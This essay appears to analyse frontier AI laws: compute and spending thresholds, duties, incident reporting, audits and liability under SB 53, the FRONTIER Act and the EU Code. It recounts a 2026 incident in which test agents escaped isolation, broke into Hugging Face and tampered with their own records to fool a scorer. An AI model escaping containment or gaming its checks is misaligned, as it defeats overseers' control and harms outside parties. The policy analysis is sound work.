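Transformer also argues that someone has to choose which models to test, and that without a threshold every new model would need expensive tests, which would hurt start-ups most. To use invented figures, suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them are above the threshold, and a proper set of tests costs $1 million per model. Testing every model would cost $1 billion, compared with $20 million for testing only those above the threshold.

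Using compute to filter which models get tested deals well with over-inclusion but not with under-inclusion. If one of the 980 models below the threshold is dangerous, nobody tests it, so even good tests can't correct the mistake. The filter therefore works only while dangerous capabilities appear first in models above the threshold, and a law would need something else to deal with the copies and distilled versions that follow.

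The reply also doesn't apply to narrow scientific models. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent, and it covers only foundation models, which must be "designed for generality of output". It would not cover a specialised model for designing viruses, whatever the model's size. One of Newsom's complaints about SB 1047 was that it left out specialised models, and that complaint is still fair.

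### Cost and tested capability

A cost test is easy for legislators to understand and protects small companies directly. SB 1047's $100 million condition made no difference in 2024, because any training run of 10^26 operations cost more than that. But if the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost about $25 million after four years, and the bill would exempt models as capable as those it was written to cover.

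The cost condition replaced one that broadened the bill's coverage. The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model whose training could reasonably be expected to make it perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the change shifted the bill from guarding against missing efficient models to guarding against covering cheap ones.

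Maldonado goes further, proposing that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, to write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risks and update it regularly. This approach has broad appeal in principle because testing whether a model can help with pathogens measures the danger much more directly than counting the arithmetic operations used to train it.

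A law can't easily use capability tests to decide which developers must run them. A developer learns whether its model meets the definition only by examining it, so if not knowing lets it escape regulation, it has a reason not to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive perverse, and particularly harmful while the public relies on the companies for most of its information. They add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that researchers still dispute which properties should cause alarm.

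The EU combines the approaches. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches the most advanced models, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, which could include the 50-billion-parameter model. This is the best of the existing designs for distilled models, though it gives developers less certainty. It also depends on the Commission noticing the model, which may not happen when the developer has no duty to report it.

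### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-based regulation* applies to companies based on their characteristics as companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They don't insist on that figure, and suggest that a law could count only spending on computing.

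Their main reason is that much of the risk isn't in any single model, so rules about the properties of a frontier model don't cover it. A company might guard a powerful training method so carelessly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a dangerous release. It might run hundreds of small models as a team, each below the compute threshold.

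They compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates medicines largely product by product, because drugs take years to develop and a finished pill doesn't become riskier when something goes wrong at the company that made it. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because financial products change quickly and a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. An AI service that its developer continuously updates and monitors is more like a financial product than a medicine. The July break-in supports the comparison, since much of what went wrong was organisational, including the advice to carry on after an alarm.

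Spending is also simpler to track than training methods, and a legislature would need to revise the threshold less often. But a company-based test is even more likely than a compute threshold to miss cheap dangerous models. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the distilled model in the example costs about $6 million to train, so its developer would be far below a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan could answer that such a model follows an expensive one, and that the purpose of the law is to learn about new dangers where they first arise. That purpose is reasonable, but it means choosing the leading-edge meaning of "frontier" and leaving the models that follow to other laws.

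The trigger for a law doesn't determine which duties the law imposes. A law can use compute to identify a developer and then regulate the whole company, including its security and staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention this combination as a possibility.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act is a mixture of this kind. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, described it as setting obligations according to what a system can do, but the bill's tiers contain no capability test. They use compute and money:

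| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Reports on new models and on incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue over $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue over $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed outside body |

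The money figures are totals for the preceding 36 months, recalculated monthly, and they include affiliated companies so that a developer can't escape a tier by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Because the figures are totals, a single year of high revenue and spending can move a company up a tier. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, said it focuses "only on the handful of companies" with the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His description fits the upper tiers, but the lowest tier has no financial condition, so it will grow as computing becomes cheaper.

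California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the discussion draft Obernolte and Trahan published in June used the same threshold. They replaced it before introducing the bill in July, which matters for companies whose revenue and spending don't match. Each hypothetical company below has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and spread its spending evenly over three years.

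| Company | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab: no revenue, $4.5 billion spent on AI | Not large | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Young company: revenue of $30 million a year, $1.5 billion spent | Not large | Large | Not covered |
| Software company: revenue of $600 million a year, $0.8 billion spent | Large | Lowest tier | Not covered |
| Market leader: revenue of $2 billion a year, $12 billion spent | Large | Very large | Covered |

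The federal test is better than California's revenue test at covering young companies that spend heavily on powerful models long before they earn much. Revenue is a poor measure of danger because a model can be dangerous without having any customers.

For the same reason, the FRONTIER Act's failure to cover some research labs is a serious gap. A company can raise billions from investors, train models for its own use and sell nothing. Because the bill requires companies to meet both a spending and a revenue condition, that company stays in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a safety framework, however much it spends. Outsiders may also know least about this sort of company. Removing the revenue condition would close the gap. The billion-dollar spending condition already excludes ordinary start-ups and universities, so it is hard to see whom the revenue condition is meant to protect.

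A company that spent $5 billion on AI but kept every model at 9 × 10^25 operations would also be outside the bill entirely, because a developer must first meet the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover that company.

### A threshold that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act would allow the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, to raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but not to lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. Any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

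The same clause requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level most likely to include the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. The factors to weigh include inflation, the cost of training, and advances in hardware and algorithmic efficiency.

Some of these factors favour an increase. Inflation makes $1 billion a lower bar each year, and cheaper chips let more developers train models with over 10^26 operations. More efficient algorithms favour a decrease. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. The fall would be steeper under Ball's estimate of a fivefold yearly gain. If testers found in 2026 that models at 10^26 could give serious help with a biological weapon, the threshold would have to be close to the EU's by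 2028 to include the models presenting that risk. The Under Secretary would be required to choose that level but would have no power to adopt it.

A court would probably hold that the limit on the power prevails, so the threshold would stay at 10^26 even as models trained with less compute became dangerous. An increase might also be hard to undo. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and then learned that this was a mistake, opponents could argue that going back is a decrease, which the clause doesn't authorise. The better reading may be that repealing the regulation restores the statutory figure, but the bill doesn't settle this.

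One argument for a one-way clause is that it assures smaller developers that an official can't bring them under the law without a vote in Congress. Another is that it fits the use of "frontier" to mean the leading edge, since the largest training runs keep growing and a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. But if the sponsors want a one-way clause, the instruction to include every developer that presents catastrophic risk doesn't belong in it.

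Other legislatures have given regulators more room to change the threshold. SB 1047 let an agency reset the compute figure, and the European Commission can move its threshold in either direction. One alternative is to write the threshold in *effective compute*, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as a way to account for gains in algorithmic efficiency. The threshold would then adjust automatically, but developers and officials would first have to agree on how large the gains are, and compute would no longer be a simple count. A more modest amendment would let the Under Secretary designate a model below the threshold once tests show it has a listed capability. Small developers would then lose their assurance only if their model had been shown to be dangerous.

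### Regulating use instead of models

Many opponents of these laws would avoid the problem of thresholds by regulating what people do with AI. Newsom leaned this way in his SB 1047 veto message, where he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The approach is appealing because a model causes harm only if someone misuses it or it acts on its own.

A law on uses of AI isn't always less burdensome than one on frontier developers, because it can reach almost every company in the economy instead of a small number of developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 proposal that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that a business might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social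 media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

That bill was about discrimination, so it is only a partial test of the idea. The pathways to catastrophe are a better one.

Using **biological or chemical weapons** is already a grave crime, and someone planning a mass killing won't comply with a requirement to file an impact assessment. Rules on lawful businesses can do much more. Screening orders for synthetic genes acts on the materials step, where the earlier worked example cut the risk tenfold, and it works whether or not the attacker had help from AI. Critics of model regulation are right that this may be the most valuable measure on the pathway, but it doesn't act on the know-how step. A use-based law could require chat service operators to refuse dangerous requests, but the operator is usually the developer, and there is no operator when someone runs an open-weight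 model on a private computer.

The case for regulating use rather than models is strongest for cyberattacks. Attackers and defenders need the same skill to find a flaw, so restricting the model hurts both, while a rule on use can restrict only the attacker. Requiring hospitals and power companies to isolate their systems also helps against every attacker, including those with foreign or stolen models. But criminal law applies after the attack and needs a defendant within reach. If a model lets one person abroad attack hundreds of targets in a week, the company running the model may be the only party able to see the misuse in time, which again makes the developer the natural party to put a duty on.

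The position fails for **loss of control**. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the dangerous tendencies arise in training, that users have little ability to detect them, and that users may be the victims. The July incident had no outside user to regulate. OpenAI built the model, chose the test and ran the agents, so any rule on use strict enough to cover the incident would have had to regulate developers.

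## Which duties act on which risk

After deciding which developers to cover, a legislature must choose which duties to impose on them. A duty is worth imposing only if it makes a step toward catastrophe less likely or makes another duty more effective.

### Five kinds of duty

Suppose lawmakers want to stop thieves from copying a model's *weights*, its trained parameters. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The lawmakers could choose among five kinds of duty:

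- *Disclosure.* The developer must publish a description of how it protects the weights.
- *Planning*, which scholars call management-based regulation. The developer must study how a thief could get in, write a plan to prevent it, and follow the plan. It decides what the plan contains.
- *Performance standard.* The developer must achieve a result by any means it likes. For example, a hired team of professional hackers must fail to reach the weights in a month of trying.
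- *Prescribed measure.* The developer must do one particular thing, such as keep the weights on machines with no internet connection.
- *Liability.* The developer owes nothing in advance, but pays if someone steals the weights and does harm.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when planning duties make sense. A performance standard works if officials can measure the result at a reasonable cost. A prescribed measure works if companies are similar enough for one method to suit them all and officials know which method that is. Planning duties are for the remaining cases, where results are hard to measure and companies differ. Food safety is a standard example. Inspectors can't test every piece of meat for bacteria, and plants differ, so American rules require each plant to identify and control its own hazards.

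Frontier AI fits this description too. Nobody can measure the yearly chance that a model will contribute to a mass killing, and developers train and test their models in different ways. The drawback of planning duties is that a company may ignore its plan, however impressive, or faithfully follow a weak one. Still, there is some evidence that these duties work. The economist Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories in American states that required pollution-prevention plans cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, though the effect lasted only about six years.

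Lawmakers also have to decide how specific to make each duty. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts broad principles ("AI systems should be safe and secure") with detailed rules, such as a requirement to test models using a named protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would help most.

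For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, which can give way to more detailed rules later. They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and that regulators urgently build up their own expertise. They explicitly base this advice on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but aren't motivated by the public's interests. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty.

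Most of these assumptions still look right, but some safety practices are newer than others. Tests for whether a model deceives its developer are immature, while isolating a network from the internet is a decades-old practice, and it was the one that failed in July 2026. A specific rule on isolation may therefore already be sensible, and Schuett and colleagues allow for some early rules of this kind.

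The advice also works only if lawmakers combine broad requirements with close oversight, because without oversight developers decide what the requirements mean. California's SB 53 adopted the broad requirements without the close oversight. The FRONTIER Act would add outside assessors and an official with power to write minimum requirements.

### Matching duties to steps

| Duty | Kind | Step it acts on |
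|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Planning | Theft of a model |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Planning | Know-how for weapons; skill at cyberattack |
| Isolating and monitoring models during training and tests | Prescribed measure | Loss of control: escape and detection |
| Keeping the ability to shut a model down | Prescribed measure | Loss of control: stopping it |
| Reporting incidents | Disclosure | Loss of control: the next occurrence |
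| Protecting whistleblowers | Supports other duties | Concealment of a danger or a breach |
| Outside audits and assessments | Support other duties | Whichever step the safeguards protect |
| Screening orders for synthetic genes | Prescribed measure, on sellers | Materials for a biological weapon |
| Paying for harm | Liability | Every step the developer controls, if it expects to be sued |
| Publishing a model's release date, languages and types of output | Disclosure | **None** |
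| Registering owners and offices | Disclosure | **None directly** |

A capability test reduces risk only if a bad result leads somebody to add a safeguard or hold the model back. An incident report comes too late to prevent the incident it describes, but it can help prevent a repeat at the same company or at a rival with the same weakness.

Weight security deserves more attention than it usually gets, because many other safeguards depend on it. A developer may train its model to refuse dangerous requests and ban customers who keep making them, but neither measure stops someone who has stolen the weights.

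The duties that match no step are mostly harmless, and with registration officials at least know whom to call. But some developers can leave catastrophic risk out of reports that ought to cover it. Under AGORA's copy of SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, but only a large one must include its assessments of catastrophic risk. The research lab in the earlier example, with $4.5 billion of spending and no revenue, would have to publish its model's languages and release date, but not whether the model can help make a weapon. The FRONTIER Act has much the same gap, because it requires a report on each assessment made under the developer's framework but doesn't require developers in the lowest tier to have a framework.

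### Screening gene orders

The duties on AI developers don't act on the materials step, where a 90 percent block cut the risk tenfold in the earlier example. Sellers of synthetic DNA can act on it by comparing each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is.

By the end of 2025 no federal statute required sellers to screen. In 2024 the White House's science office issued a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from sellers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and it missed the deadline. Even in full force, the framework would not have covered an attacker who paid with private money. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023, aimed at the sellers themselves, did not pass. The European Commission proposed screening duties in December 2025 as part of a Biotech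 Act.

An attacker can try to evade screening by splitting an order among several sellers or looking for one that doesn't screen. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign the genes for known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers patched it, the software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. A screening duty has a big advantage over most duties on AI developers because researchers can test it by sending orders and counting how many get through.

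### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice and the FRONTIER Act all require frameworks, model reports and incident reports. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding, and following the Code is the simplest way to show compliance.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published; developer decides the content under set headings | Sent to the EU's AI Office; developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must not proceed if a model fails them | Published; an official sets minimum requirements |
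| Report on each model | Published by release | Sent to the AI Office by release; public summary where needed | Published by release |
| Models used internally | Summary of risk assessments to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Risk assessment throughout a model's life | Summary to the Commerce Department every three months, or on another schedule that the official accepts |
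| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) | $1 million per violation per day |

SB 53 makes a large developer describe how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, applies safeguards, secures its weights, uses outside evaluators, responds to incidents and manages the risks of internal use. The developer must then follow what it wrote, and can be fined if it doesn't. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the final votes, notes that the bill sets no particular standard for any of these practices.

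This gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to delay any release until outside experts have tested the model for a month, and another promises to "consider" outside testing. If both release after a week of tests, only the first has broken the law, and its lawyers will probably advise a weaker promise next time. A developer can also change its framework and release the model the next day, because SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification.

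Minimum requirements would reduce the problem, since no company could promise less than the minimum. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write these requirements and would review them every year, and the 30-day rule would stay in place.

The federal bill is also stronger on redactions. Both texts let a developer black out trade secrets and security details. California only requires the developer to keep the unredacted version for five years, while the federal bill would require the developer to send it to the Under Secretary.

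SB 53 has a stronger honesty rule than the FRONTIER Act. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The FRONTIER Act's ban in the same part of the bill covers only statements in the transparency report that the developer knows to be inaccurate, so it would not cover a misleading framework, press release or blog post.

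### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

The July 2026 break-in is the obvious trial for a definition of "critical safety incident". Both definitions have four parts.

| What counts | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification | Only if death or bodily injury results | Always | Not established |
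| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always | Fits the federal wording only |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Arguable |

Under SB 53, the most serious known loss of control over an AI system was not reportable as a loss of control because nobody was hurt. It could be reportable only as deception, which has no injury requirement. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) overlooked the deception provision when it described the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise.

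The episode is a borderline fit for the deception wording, and a company that preferred not to report it would have had a respectable legal argument. The wording excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. Some agents had tampered with their own records, which suggests deception, but they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could also have argued that the episode didn't demonstrate a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or a billion-dollar loss.

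The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the injury condition among the late amendments made in response to opponents, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

It also undermines the law's emergency rule. SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours to alert the authorities if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control becomes a critical safety incident only once it has killed or injured someone. So the 24-hour rule doesn't apply when an escaped model is about to cause its first death, unless the model has also deceived its developer. The FRONTIER Act has a similar 24-hour rule without this defect, because any loss of control counts.

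Under the federal wording, the July incident would clearly have been reportable, but the deadline depends on when the loss of control began. A developer has 72 hours to report from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in May was already a loss of control, the report was due more than five weeks before the break-in, when a warning might have prevented it. If loss of control began only with the attack, the report would have come after Hugging Face's public disclosure.

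The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so both readings are possible. A broad reading would create a lot of paperwork. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those cases may have been trivial. A workable definition might cover any case where a model gets past a barrier meant to contain it and reaches a system outside the developer's control. It would include the May warning but exclude a model that merely ignores an instruction inside its test environment.

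The EU's Code of Practice takes a middle course, with reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for other serious harm. A break-in at another company could fall under the five-day deadline even if no one was injured. However, the AI Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, so it is uncertain how far they cover a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

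California may soon change its definition. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to a range of loss-of-control incidents. His advisers replied in November that the state should require reports on more kinds of incident and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

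Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to act earlier by requiring monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The company also wants stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's own security controls. These proposals fit the July failure better than any reporting rule, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. They would still need to specify who responds to an alarm, because OpenAI let the test continue after an alarm in June.

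### Whistleblowers

If a company conceals a danger, the other duties stop working, and often only its staff can reveal the danger. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

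An employee who sues needs to show only that the report probably contributed to a dismissal or demotion. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

The whistleblower protection is weak because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover an engineer on another team who discovers a danger. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but much of what frontier developers do is dangerous without being illegal. Legislators also removed contractors from the protected group. CalMatters reports that Newsom's advisers now recommend adding contractors and former employees. The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, already protects both.

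The FRONTIER Act appears to have no equivalent. The section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes no protection against retaliation, although the bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially. The omission is surprising because the bill relies heavily on reports that only insiders could contradict.

### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

A *compliance audit* checks whether a developer followed its own framework, while an *adequacy assessment* checks whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will review every security alarm within a day. If they do, the developer passes a compliance audit, even if staff dismiss every alarm without investigating it. Somebody assessing adequacy would point out that a day is a long delay when AI agents can take thousands of actions in that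 time.

SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

In 2026 California passed two laws about auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 sets up a framework for *independent verification organizations*, which can assess systems and models for safety and risk, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). AB 1405 is therefore closer to compliance and SB 813 to adequacy. As Jefferson Public Radio points out, neither law requires companies to hire an auditor, so on their own they don't act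 on any step of any pathway. They would matter if the legislature made audits compulsory, which Newsom's advisers have recommended.

The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of check, but would reserve the adequacy assessment for very large developers. A licensed verification organization would carry out the assessment, which would also cover models the developer uses only internally. The organization would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the organization would have seven more to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. If the organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72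 hours for a possible emergency order.

The bill does not clearly require the company to accept the advice. Its section on verification sets penalties for failing to hire an assessor, refusing access or failing to respond, but none for responding and declining the recommended fix. The Under Secretary's regulations might fill this gap, but the point is important enough that it should be in the statute.

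#### The test that assessors would apply

Assessors would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and carries a 2 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion a year, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes the benchmark. A $10 million safeguard that cut the chance to 0.5 percent would reduce the expected loss by $15 billion, but the benchmark wouldn't require it because the model already passes.

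The benchmark also allows a higher risk when a model is more beneficial. With benefits of $50 billion, the model could have up to a 5 percent yearly chance of causing the catastrophe, and doubling the benefits would raise that limit to 10 percent. Many of the benefits would go to the developer and its customers, while the victims might be people who had never used the model.

One reason to count benefits is that a test that ignored them could block a model that cures diseases because of a remote danger. A better test would count them without excusing developers who skip cheap precautions. In American injury law, a common way to judge carelessness is to ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Under that approach, the developer would have to adopt the $10 million safeguard. British workplace safety law similarly requires employers to reduce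 risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Congress could keep the present benchmark as a minimum and add a duty of this kind.

#### Can anyone do the work?

Sceptics of compulsory audits doubt that auditors will report honestly on a company that pays them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers they hope to work with again, CalMatters reports. The FRONTIER Act would ban financial interests between a developer and its compliance auditor and forbid payments that depend on the result. Verification organizations would have to show independence from the industry and disclose their funding. But the soft pressure comes from developers choosing whom to hire, which they would still do.

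Newsom's advisers suggest that the state consider assigning evaluators instead. The best evidence for that idea comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a large experiment there, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

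The experiment's results don't transfer perfectly to AI, because a second inspector can repeat a chimney measurement to check whether the first reported it falsely, while AI assessors have no agreed test to repeat. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by having each applicant for an assessor's licence propose its own benchmarks and methods for the Under Secretary's approval. An assessor whose methods became obsolete would lose its licence. Methods could then improve without new legislation, but developers could also choose the most lenient approved method.

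Qualified people are scarce too. The bill allows assessors to subcontract specialised work, requires a yearly federal report on the market, and delays the duty until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organization that can take on a client. The delay is realistic, but the duty would never begin if no suitable organization applied.

To attract applicants, the bill also protects licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, a small non-profit might not dare to assess a model that could cause a trillion-dollar loss. But the protection also gives careless assessors less to fear. The main remaining deterrent is the threat of losing their licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately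 safeguarded, unless the assessor had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored.

### Liability

Liability's main advantage over the other duties is that nobody has to know in advance what the developer should do. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and badly when companies couldn't pay for the harm or might never face a suit.

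Frontier developers understand their models better than officials do, but both of Shavell's problems with liability also apply. At the $13.7 million per death used earlier, an attack that killed a million people would cost $13.7 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay about 7 percent of that. Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would cut the chance of the attack by a tenth of a percentage point. It would prevent $13.7 billion of expected harm but save the company only $1 billion in expected damages, so a company guided by liability alone wouldn't buy it. Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used, especially if the model was open-weight.

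As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse, so that a developer pays for the risk it took while it is still solvent. Judges would then have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and the difficulty of making such estimates also makes performance standards hard to write.

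SB 53 adds little liability. Only the Attorney General can seek its penalties, and people harmed by a model have to rely on general law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

### The record so far

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, longer than any other state's frontier AI law. The legislature acknowledged in the bill that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them did so consistently. The law's most certain effect has been to turn those promises into obligations. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework in December 2025.

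The first prominent allegation of a breach came within weeks. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied a breach, and the two sides disagreed about which safeguards OpenAI's own framework required. The group argued that OpenAI should have clarified the framework before the release if it was unclear. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

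The largest enforcement action relies on laws older than SB 53. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena. He sued on 16 November. The front of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

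Bonta's allegations that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies sound like breaches of SB 53. He may have sued under older laws because the only remedy that SB 53's enforcement section gives the Attorney General is a fine of at most $1 million per violation, and he also wants a court to change how OpenAI operates. The suit supports the view that existing law can address much of the risk, but less strongly than it seems to, because the state sued four months after the break-in and says that OpenAI still hasn't given it details of all the incidents. A clear duty to report losses of control would have required OpenAI to provide those details without a subpoena.

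There is no public count of the incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first summary, which will omit company names, before 1 January 2027. The Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports is due from the same date. In the EU, the Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine their providers. A request for information isn't a finding of breach, and the AI Act protects confidential business information in the replies, so outsiders will learn most from any formal decisions.

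No one has yet shown that any duty in these laws reduces catastrophic risk. The evidence that planning and auditing can work comes from factories. A few more years without a catastrophe will not show whether the duties work, because catastrophes are rare with or without a law.

Losses of control may be common enough to measure, though. If a developer had 80 in one year and 40 in the next, with a similar amount of testing, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the drop. Officials could then compare companies that adopted a safeguard with companies that didn't, but only if every developer reported every such incident under one definition. A company could currently have 80 such incidents and comply with SB 53 without reporting any of them.

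## When a government may halt a model

Most mistakes in the duties described so far are easy to correct. A badly designed reporting form, for example, wastes staff time until someone amends it. But an order to halt a model takes effect at once, often on evidence that nobody has had time to check. Halting a safe model deprives many people of a tool they rely on, including those who use it to defend networks, while the harm from leaving a dangerous model running may be impossible to undo.

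A law that lets a government halt a model must specify what officials must believe about the model (the *trigger*), who decides, how much proof they need, and how long the order lasts.

### The June 2026 suspension

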